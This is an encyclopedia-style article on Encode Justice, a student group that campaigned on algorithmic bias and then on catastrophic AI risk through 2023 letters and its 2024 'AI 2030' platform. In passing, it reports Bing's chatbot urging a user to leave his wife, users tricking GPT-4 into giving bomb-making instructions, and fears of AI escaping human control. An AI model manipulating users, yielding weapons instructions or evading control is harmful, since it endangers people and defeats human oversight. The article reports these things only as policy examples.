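# Encode Justice and catastrophic AI risk, 2023–2024: its chapters, its letters and the "AI 2030" platform

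## The group and its student chapters

Encode Justice was an organisation of high school and college students that campaigned for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Sneha Revanur founded it in California in July 2020, when she was 15, to oppose the courts' use of biased algorithms. In 2023 and 2024 the group also campaigned on the dangers of far more capable AI, first in letters to Washington and then in AI 2030, a platform of 22 demands on world leaders that it published in May 2024.

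Encode Justice was founded to promote algorithmic justice, the effort to stop automated systems from treating people unfairly, for example by race, in courts, policing, schools or hiring. It later took up catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm, for example by helping someone make weapons or by escaping human control. This concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People who argue about AI policy tend to divide by which problem they put first. Researchers and groups on the AI ethics side start from documented present harms such as bias and surveillance, while those on the AI safety side start from catastrophic risk. Accelerationists, a third group, want AI developed fast and regard most regulation of it as harmful. Encode Justice started out firmly on the AI ethics side.

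### The score and the ballot measure

Revanur traces her interest to ProPublica's May 2016 story *Machine Bias*. The story examined COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked them against arrest records for the next two years.

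The pattern of false positives struck her. These were people whom the software rated medium or high risk but who had no new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) as medium or high risk. Errors in the other direction favoured white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had low scores, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

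Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, denied that this was bias. It argued, as ProPublica reported in a reply, that the score sorted Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica's own tables support this. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Both claims can be true because the rearrest rates differed, at 51% for the Black defendants in the sample and 39% for the white ones. A group with more rearrests gets more high scores. If a similar share of those scores is wrong, the errors fall on a smaller pool of people who were not rearrested, so a larger fraction of that pool is wrongly labelled. The dispute is therefore more about which errors matter than about arithmetic, and Revanur sided with the wrongly labelled defendants.

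In 2020 Californians voted on a law that would have used tools of this kind. The legislature had passed the law, Senate Bill 10, in 2018 to abolish cash bail, but a referendum had put it on hold. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25*, jails would have released most people held for misdemeanours within 12 hours. Most others would have been assessed within 36 hours, with a risk score as one input. Staff would generally have had to release low-risk people, local court rules would have decided what happened to medium-risk people, and high-risk people would have stayed in jail until their first hearing. The tools added up points for traits such as being under 22 or having missed court dates. Metz, in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, a CNN Business report of September 2021, noted that such software was not known to use AI, which is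 slightly awkward for an AI campaign group that started with this issue.

Revanur began with about 15 teenage volunteers, most of whom she knew from school. They held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters, arguing that scores built on age and arrest history would carry racial inequality in policing into the courts. Mrudula Rapaka, a student in Virginia, started calling Californian voters after seeing Revanur's posts on Instagram, according to *'An uprising'*, a June 2021 Thomson Reuters Foundation story in The Christian Science Monitor.

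Voters rejected the law, which kept cash bail in place and blocked a statewide mandate for the algorithms. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* records 9,358,226 votes against (56.4%) and 7,232,380 in favour (43.6%), the "13% margin" that the group has cited ever since. It is unclear how much credit the students can claim, since the gap was more than two million votes and powerful groups also opposed the law. LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* names the bail bond industry, whose business was at risk, along with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California and the California NAACP, which wanted to end cash bail but distrusted the scores. The vote did not remove algorithms already in use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, pointed out afterwards that 49 of California's 58 counties already had such tools in their bail systems.

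### How the network ran

With the campaign over, Revanur kept its volunteers and widened the group's focus, at first mostly to facial recognition in schools and policing. By September 2021, Metz reported, the group had absorbed a smaller student organisation called Data4Humanity and had an executive team of 15 students, 12 of them still in high school.

The basic unit was the chapter, which could cover a state, a country or a single campus. Encode Justice called its chapters "autonomous" on its website in 2024 and invited any student to join one or launch a new one. Joining took little. Encode Justice's sign-up form for one chapter asked applicants to rank three teams and write at least three sentences about their first choice, with no experience required. The form describes the same three teams for every chapter:

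- The policy team researched and drafted proposals for what the group called its internal think tank.
- The advocacy team took those proposals to legislators, held town halls, and ran phone, text and email banks.
- The education team helped to write the curriculum for workshops in schools and at hackathons.

Students also coordinated the chapters. Kashyap Rajesh joined after a facial-recognition system misidentified him at his Illinois high school. He led the Illinois chapter and was coordinating all the chapters by his sophomore year. He told Boston University that he might meet the Korea chapter one morning and the Egypt chapter the next, over Zoom and Slack. He also said the pandemic had been "a blessing in disguise" for a group founded online. In mid-2021 the coordinators paired chapters to share town halls and call campaigns. Encode Justice's site also listed a student advisory council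 that covered seven subjects, from criminal justice to national security.

Volunteers ran phone banks, usually at weekends, to press officials on a particular bill. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by June 2021 the group had met with more than 20 elected officials and had worked on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State. That September, members joined the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement in a week of action for a state ban on facial recognition in schools, mostly by getting students to contact local officials and post about the ban. The group also lobbied in Washington, D.C. Revanur told Drollette in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 2024) that in 2022 the group had pressed senators and the White House science office to revive the stalled Blueprint for an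 AI Bill of Rights. The White House released it that year as a set of principles with no legal force.

The group reached the most people through workshops. Vidya Bharadwaj, the education director in 2021, emailed high school teachers offering to speak to their classes by Zoom. In a talk to a computer science class in Mississippi, she explained algorithmic bias using a house-pricing model that undervalues Black-owned homes. She estimated that such talks had reached more than 3,000 students in four months. By 2024 the group reported a total above 20,000 on its website, although a volunteer quoted further down the same page still gave the figure as 5,000.

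Individual campaigns are less well documented, and where one had a result, the students were among many people pushing for it. In Minneapolis, members spoke at a public hearing on police use of facial recognition, and in early 2021 the city council voted unanimously for a ban. In *Act Now to Ban Facial Recognition in Minneapolis* (2021), the ACLU of Minnesota thanks coalition partners and the hundreds of residents who signed, called and testified. The evidence supports little more than Encode Justice's own claim that it "contributed to" ordinances in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle.

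The North Carolina chapter best shows what an ordinary chapter did. Its leader, Siri M., described the work to EFF in June 2024. Most members lived around the Research Triangle. They had lobbied the Cary city council to adopt an ACLU model bill on police surveillance, with support from Emancipate NC and others, and the state legislature to pass a bill on social media addiction and young people's data. The interview mentions no vote on either bill. Members had also collected students' testimony about surveillance in schools. The chapter also wrote a memo on the state's technology policy for legislators and the press. The memo was part of the StateAI Project, a joint effort that Revanur (2024) presented on 31 May as "brought to you by our U.S. chapters".

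As part of a consultation, the French chapter sent the European Commission recommendations for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's talks on AI rules. It called for environmental protection, transparency, AI education and ethical oversight, according to Encode's *Our Chapters*, a later version of the group's chapter page. There is no sign of what the Commission did with the recommendations.

### Growth and money

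All figures for the group's size come from the group itself, usually through journalists, and they do not always agree. Revanur has variously said that it started with 10 friends and classmates, 15 volunteers, and "20 or 30 kids". On 1 May 2023, Politico's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI* reported 600 members in 30 countries. Nine days later, The Williams Record, her college newspaper, reported 600 members in 40 countries. Time reported 800 members in September 2023, but InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, still listed "over 600" in October.

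| Date | Members | Chapters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | 20 to 30 | – | Drollette |
| June 2021 | – | more than a dozen in the U.S. | The Christian Science Monitor |
| September 2021 | about 250 | – | Metz |
| Undated, probably 2022 | – | more than 40 | Boston University |
| May 2023 | 600 | – | *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI* |
| September 2023 | 800 | – | Time |
| Late 2023 | about 900 | – | Drollette |
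| Mid-2024 | about 1,000 | more than 50 | Encode Justice |

Members and chapters are counted separately, and neither count measures activity. A chapter could cover a whole country or a single campus. If every member in 2024 belonged to a chapter, the average chapter had about 20 students. The upward trend is still clear enough, and the steepest recorded rise, from 600 to about 900, came within 2023. Revanur credited the timing, telling Drollette that interest in AI had exploded that year and that the group would not have had the attention otherwise.

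The network had little money at first. In 2021 Metz cited grants including $5,000 from the We Are Family Foundation, and everyone involved was a volunteer. By May 2023 the main funder was the Omidyar Network, the "social change venture" of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The group's website also listed the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, America's Promise Alliance, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. InfluenceWatch identified the group's fiscal sponsor as Future Incubator, a joint programme of the advocacy group March On and its youth arm, Future Coalition. A fiscal sponsor is an established organisation that receives and administers donations on behalf of a smaller group. Critics later raised the group's funding as an issue.

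### From volunteers to staff

The group shortened its name to Encode in the second half of 2024. EFF still called it Encode Justice in June, and the new name was in use by about the end of the year. The chapters continued under the new name. On its later chapter page, the group claims 1,300 students, more than in any earlier count, and still invites newcomers to start a chapter. It also rewrote a sentence on its site that had praised members for standing up to "school surveillance in New Jersey", so that it instead describes them as "advancing AI safety bills in California".

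Revanur spoke of the volunteer network in the past tense when Qureshi (2026) interviewed her on 26 and 28 May 2026. The interview was for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation concerned with risks from AI, which posted it on 9 July. By then Encode was a professional organisation with its own general counsel, and it sponsored state bills and negotiated their text. Qureshi asked why it had left the grassroots just as the public was growing angry about AI. Revanur answered that unpaid high school and college students were hard to organise and that it was "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". She said the network could get people in a given state to call their member of Congress, but that this achieved too little for the effort it took.

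The founder was defending a decision already made, and she judged the chapters only by legislation, which leaves out the classroom talks. Still, what is known of the chapters' legislative campaigns mostly supports her view. The two clear results, in California and Minneapolis, were both won by broad coalitions.

Her second reason was mainly about honesty. People's views on AI are varied and often half-formed, she said, and she did not want to claim to be "the voice of the people" or exaggerate support that might not exist. Encode now looks for groups that already hold a firm position, such as child-safety campaigners and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and lets them speak for themselves.

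## The turn to catastrophic risk and the letters of 2023

At the start of 2023, Encode Justice still campaigned mainly against surveillance and biased scoring. By late October it was asking Congress to stop companies from releasing advanced AI until they had shown it was safe. The change is easiest to follow through three open letters with different co-signers and quite different requests.

### May: seats for young people

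On 1 May 2023, Revanur led ten youth organisations in writing to congressional leaders and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Politico, which received the letter first, reported that the groups wanted more young people on the boards that oversee and advise on AI, and urged policymakers to "improve technical literacy in government". The second request came from Revanur's own lobbying. She said that in congressional offices her group almost always met a staffer who handled judiciary or commerce matters and knew little about technology, and that state legislatures tended to be worse.

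The signatories also went beyond these two requests, which a group concerned only with facial recognition could have made. The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice* gives the letter's title as "Youth Open Letter on AI Risks" and reports that it also demanded concrete regulation and acknowledged what Revanur called a "growing tension" between present and longer-term risks. In a profile of Revanur, The Hindu described an open letter to Congress that called for audits of AI products, more corporate accountability, and an independent regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The newspaper did not date that letter, but it was probably the May one, because the newspaper described its aim as getting young people into AI regulation and because the group named a different agency as its model in October. If so, Encode Justice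 was already asking for a federal AI regulator in the spring.

"We were somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI" (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), Revanur told Politico. She called the letter "a marking point that we're pivoting". At this stage the pivot was mostly from risk scores and face matching to chatbots. Politico attributed the growing concern to AI's potential to deceive and manipulate people, and only then mentioned the broader risks of artificial general intelligence (a system that could match humans at most mental work).

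The letter was also an attempt to unite a scattered youth movement. One co-signer, the Design It For Us Coalition, had started only at the end of March. It grew out of a campaign for a California law on children's online privacy and focused mainly on social media. Its co-chair told Politico that the existing groups had been "working in a disjointed way" and that organisers were talking to youth climate activists and to March for Our Lives, the student gun-control group. Revanur talked of endorsing candidates in 2024 and said that the risks of AI could justify "more confrontational" tactics. The steps that followed in 2023 were less confrontational: a White House meeting and two more letters.

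### Revanur's two accounts of her change of mind

In 2023, Revanur told Politico that her alarm stemmed from a New York Times article from that February about what Politico called a "seductive, conniving AI chatbot". The description fits Kevin Roose's account of a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

In 2026 she gave Qureshi a longer account that did not mention the article. She said that in 2020 she had expected society to hand more decisions to AI, with criminal justice as the model case. Her main fear was that the AI "wouldn't be good enough", and that people would overrate biased or unreliable software and defer to it because it was efficient. She described her earlier self as "a capabilities sceptic". Friends who knew about her advocacy tried to reason with her about more advanced systems, without much effect. ChatGPT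 came out during her first year of college, and using language models every day left her "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been. She now worries that society greatly underestimates what AI can do.

The two accounts are compatible. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so Revanur had a few months to get used to it before she read the article and a few more before the letter. A September 2023 profile in Time, published close to the events, offers some support for the later account. In it, Revanur recalled noticing that her friends used the chatbot for everything from emails to professors to a breakup text. In both accounts, she changed her mind almost entirely because of what she saw a system do rather than because of an argument.

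The two accounts differ in what alarmed her. The Times article was about a chatbot's behaviour towards one user, whereas her 2026 account is about how capable the models had become. The 2023 version is probably better evidence of what set off the change, since she gave it within three months. By 2026 she was speaking to an audience already worried about AI risk, and she introduced the story as one she loves telling. But the later version explains more, because it accounts for how someone could work on AI policy for nearly three years and dismiss the larger danger. If the trouble with COMPAS was that courts trusted a poor tool too much, warnings about extremely capable AI would have sounded like another case of people overrating software.

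### The meeting with Harris

On 12 July 2023 Revanur was one of ten civil society leaders who met Vice President Kamala Harris. According to Gaynor (2023), *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, they met in Harris's ceremonial office, and OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, made the opening remarks. Most of the other guests ran large, established organisations, including the AFL-CIO union federation, the older people's lobby AARP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Encode Justice described Revanur as the youngest leader invited.

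Revanur told Time that young people "deserve a seat at the table", and she had one that afternoon. Time noted that the invitation came soon after the youth letter, which suggests a link but does not establish one. She told Drollette that she had already advised OSTP on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. Administration officials at the meeting discussed how to put that blueprint into practice.

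The conversation stayed close to the group's original concerns. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil* (2023) says the guests gave examples of AI-enabled scams against older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks. CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* adds deepfakes, automated decisions about public benefits, and police use of AI. One participant said the White House gave no immediate feedback on police use, the subject closest to Encode Justice's beginnings. Officials spoke in general terms of "current and potential risks", but none of the reported examples involved a catastrophe. Ten weeks after the pivot, the group still had its best access to power through the AI ethics side.

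### October: a licence for advanced AI

Encode Justice next partnered with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. In March 2023 the institute had published a much-discussed open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. On 25 October the two organisations published *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), addressed to four senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and four members of the House. The eight recipients were split evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

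The two groups began with existing harms: algorithmic bias, disinformation, democratic erosion and job loss. They then turned to "even larger-scale risks" and gave two examples. Early reports indicated that users could trick GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions, and people could repurpose AI meant for drug discovery to design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. Both examples concern misuse, in which a person gets dangerous information from a system that follows instructions. Their case in 2023 was weaker on loss of control, the more distinctive fear of the AI safety side, for which they gave no example. They wrote only that if AI came to surpass humans at most tasks, people might struggle to control it, "with potentially existential consequences".

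The groups urged Congress to reject what they called a "false choice" between addressing documented harms and preparing for possible future catastrophes. Harris had used the phrase, a common one in Washington, in July to describe the choice between innovation and public protection. The groups argued that AI governance is "not zero-sum", so one set of rules could limit present harms and reduce future dangers. Critics would dispute this, but the groups did describe a mechanism meant to do both.

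That mechanism was a federal licence similar to one proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican.

1. The scheme would cover general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, and also high-risk uses of narrow AI, meaning software built for a single task. It would have tiers, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.
2. Independent evaluators would examine a system for social harms, including bias, discrimination and the manipulation of behaviour. They would also examine it for catastrophic risks, such as loss of control or help with making weapons of mass destruction.
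3. The developer of an advanced system would have to demonstrate that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. Otherwise the developer could not deploy it.
4. A new federal body would run the scheme, with rules for the periods before and after release that it could adapt as the technology changed.

The third step would have mattered most to the group's original cause. With COMPAS, reporters had to work out the error rates while courts were already using the software. Under a licence, the company would have had to make the case for its product before courts used it. A pretrial risk score is the sort of high-risk narrow system the groups seem to have had in mind, so the proposal was relevant even to a student who had joined over Proposition 25 and had no interest in superhuman machines.

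The joint letter was thin as a design for a regulator. It gave no threshold for "most capable" and no test for "ethical", which would be hard for a company to demonstrate. The groups' model for the new agency was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an odd choice because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and the agency steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls. What the groups described is much closer to the FDA, which has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. The letter's explicit bar was on deployment, with no matching condition on training. A company could presumably have built a dangerous model and used it internally without having to prove anything, which leaves a gap if the worry is loss of control. On this point the letter was milder than the Future of Life Institute's own demand in March, which was about training.

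The groups also made recommendations on international talks. They wrote that AI harms are "borderless", so the United States should lead discussions on shared standards, and meetings such as the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host should work towards binding agreements. They wanted China to take part alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, as well as countries that build no advanced AI but face its risks, including much of the Global South. Members of Congress do not conduct such negotiations, so the eight recipients could do little about these recommendations beyond pressing the administration. The following year, Encode Justice put its international demands directly to world leaders.

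The two organisations also echoed the May letter by asking lawmakers to give more weight to civil society, academics and the public, and to keep industry from dominating the debate. In May, the main request had been places for young people. By October, this had widened into a general call for participation and came last on the list, after the regulator and the treaty talks.

Encode Justice later reused several sentences from the October text on its home page, where it blamed "AI factionalism" for the false choice and said such factionalism "serves no one".

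### November: the harms of today

Sixteen days after the licensing letter, Encode Justice signed one with a very different emphasis, thanking Harris for a speech at the US Embassy in London. The Tech Oversight Project (2023), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, organised the letter. The 19 signatories included Access Now, Public Citizen, the two big national teachers' unions and Design It For Us, Encode Justice's partner from May. The Future of Life Institute did not sign.

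The signatories praised Harris for turning public attention to "immediate harms", and listed discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes, facial recognition and disinformation. They repeated her examples of an older man who lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father wrongly imprisoned after a biased facial-recognition match. They also cited deepfake videos in Slovakia's election and a fake audio clip of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. They asked for little beyond expressing hope that Congress would act with the same urgency, and they welcomed President Biden's new executive order on AI, which Encode Justice says it helped shape.

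The text of the October letter does not contradict this. The signatories wrote that AI's harms "are not only hypothetical or occurring in a far-off future", and the word "only" leaves room for future ones. The Tech Oversight Project was blunter in the announcement it published with the letter, contrasting today's harms with "industry-led talking points" that obscured what people were already experiencing. Many on the AI ethics side saw warnings about catastrophe the same way, and Encode Justice had issued such a warning two weeks earlier. However, Encode Justice had signed the letter, and the announcement was the Tech Oversight Project's.

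Signing both letters shows that the group was willing to join either camp and that each would accept it, which was fairly unusual in 2023. It is weaker evidence of where the group was focusing its work, because signing a thank-you letter takes almost no effort. The group's support for a bill is somewhat better evidence that its older work continued. Senator Wyden's office's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary* lists Encode Justice among the endorsers, along with Color of Change, Consumer Reports and others. The bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission set up a public repository showing which critical decisions companies had automated, what data they used and, where possible, how to contest the result. It would also have paid for 75 more staff at the commission. The bill regulated through disclosure, a more modest tool than a licence, and was aimed at the kind of software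 the group had started out opposing.

Revanur continued to raise both concerns over the following months, but she spoke more about the newer one. In January 2024 she told Drollette that groups like hers were "shifting towards making sure we can prepare for those threats" without losing sight of existing problems. She repeated the bomb and chemical-weapon examples from the October letter almost word for word, but went further than the letter in saying that people might already be at the point of losing meaningful control of AI systems.

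In February she tried to explain to The Ink (2024), in *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"*, how the two sets of problems were related. She said she did not want "us to have to wait for an A.I. Chernobyl" before politicians took the danger seriously. She described disinformation as an old problem that AI made worse by giving another tool to political actors who already had bad intentions. She saw help with biological or chemical weapons as a new threat that went beyond what people could do before. But she allowed that the weapons might also be a case of AI amplifying existing human problems, though with effects that could destabilise world politics.

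## The AI 2030 platform

Encode Justice presented its demands to world leaders on 16 May 2024. *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) lists 22 things that governments and companies should do by 2030, on subjects from chatbots and hiring software to military drones and the training of frontier models.

Sneha Revanur was 19, and her co-authors, Sunny Gandhi, Luke Drago, Adam Billen and Lysander Mawby, were all 22. Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, had just finished a computer science degree. Billen was its director of policy, and Drago advised it on AI and democracy from Britain. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2024), Gandhi wrote that the platform had taken months of research and consultation with civil society leaders, computer scientists and policymakers. Some of the people they consulted said young activists were naive to ask for so much and should settle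 for gradual change. Gandhi disagreed, arguing that rules about narrow AI problems would do nothing about frontier models that were improving within months.

The launch came five days before the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments on 21 and 22 May. Revanur told The Washington Post on launch day that "we want young people and their concerns to be on the agenda" there. She was about to vote for the first time and worried about disinformation in that year's many elections. Chuck Schumer, one of the recipients of the October 2023 letter, and other senators had published a road map for AI legislation that week. Gandhi accused Schumer of putting off action.

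Leaders at the Seoul summit agreed a declaration and a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science (UK government, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024). Nothing links either text to the students' platform. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president and one of the platform's best-known signatories, said after the summit that voluntary agreements between companies and a few nations were not enough. In the same statement, made for The Elders, the group of former leaders that she chaired, she called for binding global rules.

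### Trust, rights, work and weapons

Fourteen of the 22 demands are addressed only to governments, five only to companies and three to both. The five for companies alone all come under the first heading, trust, and none of them requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

The nine demands on trust respond to disinformation, sexual deepfakes and loneliness. The authors' main example is a fake recording that spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. They add that the party lost, which hints at a causal link they do not establish. They also worry that young people are turning to chatbots in place of friends, family and therapists. They want companies to:

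- limit the spread of deepfakes, and answer for safeguards that are easy to bypass;
- label AI-generated content with a standard symbol and name the model that made it;
- show users continuously that they are dealing with a machine;
- let users opt out of AI built into other products;
- give people control and ownership of their personal data.

Billen explained the opt-out in an interview with Quach (2024), *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, using the example of Snapchat's chatbot, which sat at the top of the app with no easy way to remove it. *AI 2030* also asks governments to require disclosure in AI-generated political advertising, fund public education about AI, and protect free speech and anonymity. It puts the burden of labelling on companies so that nobody has to prove they are human to use the internet. The ninth demand asks governments and companies to invest in better ways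 of verifying what is real, and concedes that current technology is "still insufficient". This weakens the labelling demands somewhat, since a label helps little if a forger can remove it.

The four demands on rights are the closest to the group's original cause. "AI 2030" cites the British exam algorithm that penalised schools in poor areas during the pandemic, and wrongful arrests of Black Americans after faulty facial-recognition matches. It also argues that accuracy would not be enough, because police could use an unbiased tool in neighbourhoods they already overpolice. It calls on governments to require public impact assessments and independent audits of systems that affect people's rights, give people a route to redress through a court or agency, and fund research on bias. It also wants governments and companies to monitor systems in use and change or suspend those that do harm.

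Auditors would have to measure fairness "in both treatment and outcomes". The argument over COMPAS was about which measure of fairness should count. "AI 2030" does not settle that, or say what should happen to a system that passes on one measure and fails on another. It does say that developers should look for less discriminatory alternatives, including ones that use no AI. In the case of COMPAS, that would at least have made developers consider whether a court needed a score at all.

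AI 2030 makes three economic demands, all of governments. It warns of mass displacement of workers and winner-take-all markets, with the Global South hit hardest. It cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that attributes more than half of the growth in the American wage gap between more and less educated workers since 1980 to automation. Most of that automation was not AI, so the study is better evidence of how automation can affect wages than of how AI will. AI 2030 asks governments to shift research money towards AI that helps people work rather than replacing them, such as tutoring systems, and to set up a global retraining fund. It also asks them to be "willing to consider" a universal basic income or cooperative ownership if conditions become bad enough, a request they could meet without adopting either.

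AI 2030 makes two demands about weapons, citing the semi-autonomous drones already in use in Ukraine as a warning. It argues that if a weapon acts without human oversight, it becomes nearly impossible to say who is responsible when it hits the wrong target. Such weapons could also malfunction, and an enemy could hack them. The first demand is that governments ratify a treaty against making or deploying "fully autonomous, offensive weapon systems" that lack meaningful human control, modelled on agreements such as the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. This wording covers neither defensive systems nor semi-autonomous drones like those in Ukraine. The second demand is that governments and private actors invest in AI for peacekeeping.

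### The frontier AI demands

Most of the platform's material on catastrophic risk is under its last heading, international cooperation. AI 2030 warns that new models might help non-state groups make biological weapons, run large persuasion campaigns or sabotage critical infrastructure. Governments would have to carry out all four demands.

The most ambitious proposal in "AI 2030" is a global authority to regulate AI, particularly foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. The authority would set central safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, and monitor large-scale computing resources and hardware as they move around the world. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than copies of software, so an inspector who knows where the chips are has a fair idea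 of who could train such a model. "AI 2030" would give the authority enforcement powers but have it avoid heavy rules for low-risk uses. It does not specify how countries would vote in the authority, what penalties the authority could impose, or how much hardware would trigger scrutiny.

Alongside it, governments would create a global institute for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its scientists would work on fairness, alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The institute would thus study both the bias that worries people in AI ethics and the control problem that worries people in AI safety. Another demand is that governments spread AI's benefits more evenly, especially to poorer economies, and reduce its environmental damage.

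The authors expected international agreement to take time, so they asked national governments to start at once, naming the United States, China, India, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Each should adopt rules that work at three points in a model's life:

1. Regulators would track the training of foundation models, so that they knew about a powerful system before it was finished.
2. The most advanced systems would have to undergo evaluations.
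3. Developers would be liable for harm that their negligence caused.

The licence that Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had proposed seven months earlier would have made release conditional on proof of safety. AI 2030 requires evaluations but does not say that a model must stay off the market if it fails one. Liability for negligence applies only after harm has occurred, and the injured party normally has to prove that the developer was careless. The closest provision to a bar on release is the global authority's power to limit dangerous capabilities, but that authority did not exist.

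In other respects the platform goes further. Tracking would begin at the training stage, which the licence did not cover. The letter had asked only for talks "with an eye toward" binding international agreements, while the platform specifies a body to enforce them. Overall, Encode Justice scaled back the demands that a single legislature could have met alone and expanded those that would require agreement between rival powers.

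### Three missing words

The words "existential", "catastrophic" and "licensing" do not appear in the platform's argument or demands. The October letter uses all three, including "catastrophic" three times. Their absence is striking because the platform reuses so much else from the letter. Both describe AI as a "moving target" and its risks as "borderless", and both assert a moral imperative to "future-proof for oncoming ones". The platform also keeps the drug-discovery example but tones it down. The October letter said AI could "design" tens of thousands of chemical weapons within hours, while the May platform says it could "suggest" them and gives no time frame.

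"AI 2030" reduces the emphasis on loss of control, which the letter had raised directly, more than it does the emphasis on weapons. It says rogue systems "might be used to attack critical infrastructure", which puts a human user behind the attack. The economic demands still include a warning about "human disempowerment" as a by-product of maximising capabilities, and the global institute is supposed to make models more controllable.

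The omission of "licensing" reflects a change in policy. The other two omissions mostly change what a signatory has to accept. Someone who thinks talk of human extinction is a distraction could still support a global authority because of bioweapons or election interference. The omissions are poor evidence that the group had stopped worrying about catastrophe. Four days after the launch, Gandhi wrote in Fortune that even well-meaning developers could "accidentally unleash catastrophic harms". In *We Must Put an End to AI’s Culture of Secrecy*, an opinion piece for Time that June, Revanur (2024) wrote of "potential catastrophe" if AI advised a terrorist on building a bioweapon.

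### Who signed, and why

*AI 2030*, a forum post from the day after the launch, gives an early count of over 300 signatures. Its writer argued that experts broadly agreed AI was risky but had lacked a list of policies that they had explicitly endorsed. The total on Encode Justice's signature page later reached 588. That number includes the five authors, leaders of the group's own chapters, whole organisations, and at least two people who appear twice. The prominent names came from several camps:

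- **AI safety:** Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee; and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.
- **Ethics and civil rights:** Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face; Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; and Kate Crawford, co-founder of the AI Now Institute.
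- **Politics:** Robinson; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; and Bill de Blasio, a former mayor of New York.
- **Other fields:** the economist Daron Acemoglu, the philosopher Peter Singer, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and disarmament campaigners from Peru and Colombia.

This group is broader than the co-signers of either autumn 2023 letter, and Revanur had some grounds for contrasting it in Time with a field "rife with factionalism". But the best-known politicians on the list could no longer enact the platform, and even Tang, who was still in office at the launch, left four days later.

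Few signatories gave reasons in public. In the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, Tang said she liked the platform's "comprehensive approach", with its focus on inclusivity and safety, and hoped it would help turn a "race to power" into a "race to safety". Neil Zhu Xiaohu, founder of the Centre for Safe AGI and one of two signatories from mainland China, had come across the platform through friends on social media. He said young people should be heard and he hoped for a safety-first approach. Neither singled out a demand, so it is hard to know how many of the 588 would have signed a text that called only for the global authority, or only for the bias audits.

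Gandhi wrote that over 15,000 young people in student organisations backed the platform. Revanur described the figure more carefully, as the number of people represented by the clubs and youth groups that signed. Those groups ranged from Stanford AI Alignment to McGill's pre-law society, and their members had not necessarily read the text. "AI 2030" goes further and describes Encode Justice's thousand members as representing "millions of young people". Revanur disowned this kind of claim in 2026.

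Design It For Us, the youth coalition that had joined the May 2023 letter, also signed AI 2030 but soon published its own AI platform. Its co-chair called the two platforms "complementary" in The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024*. The coalition's seven principles dealt with nearer problems, including company responsibility, business models, transparency and AI in classrooms, and did not cover weapons or a global authority.

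### What the authors expected

When Quach asked which demands were most achievable, Billen named two from the trust heading. He said President Biden's executive order had already made watermarking of AI output "relatively common sense", and that Senator Amy Klobuchar's election bill was making progress on AI in political advertising. Revanur thought the global authority would be among the hardest to achieve. She expected it to take years and to meet "plenty of international pushback".

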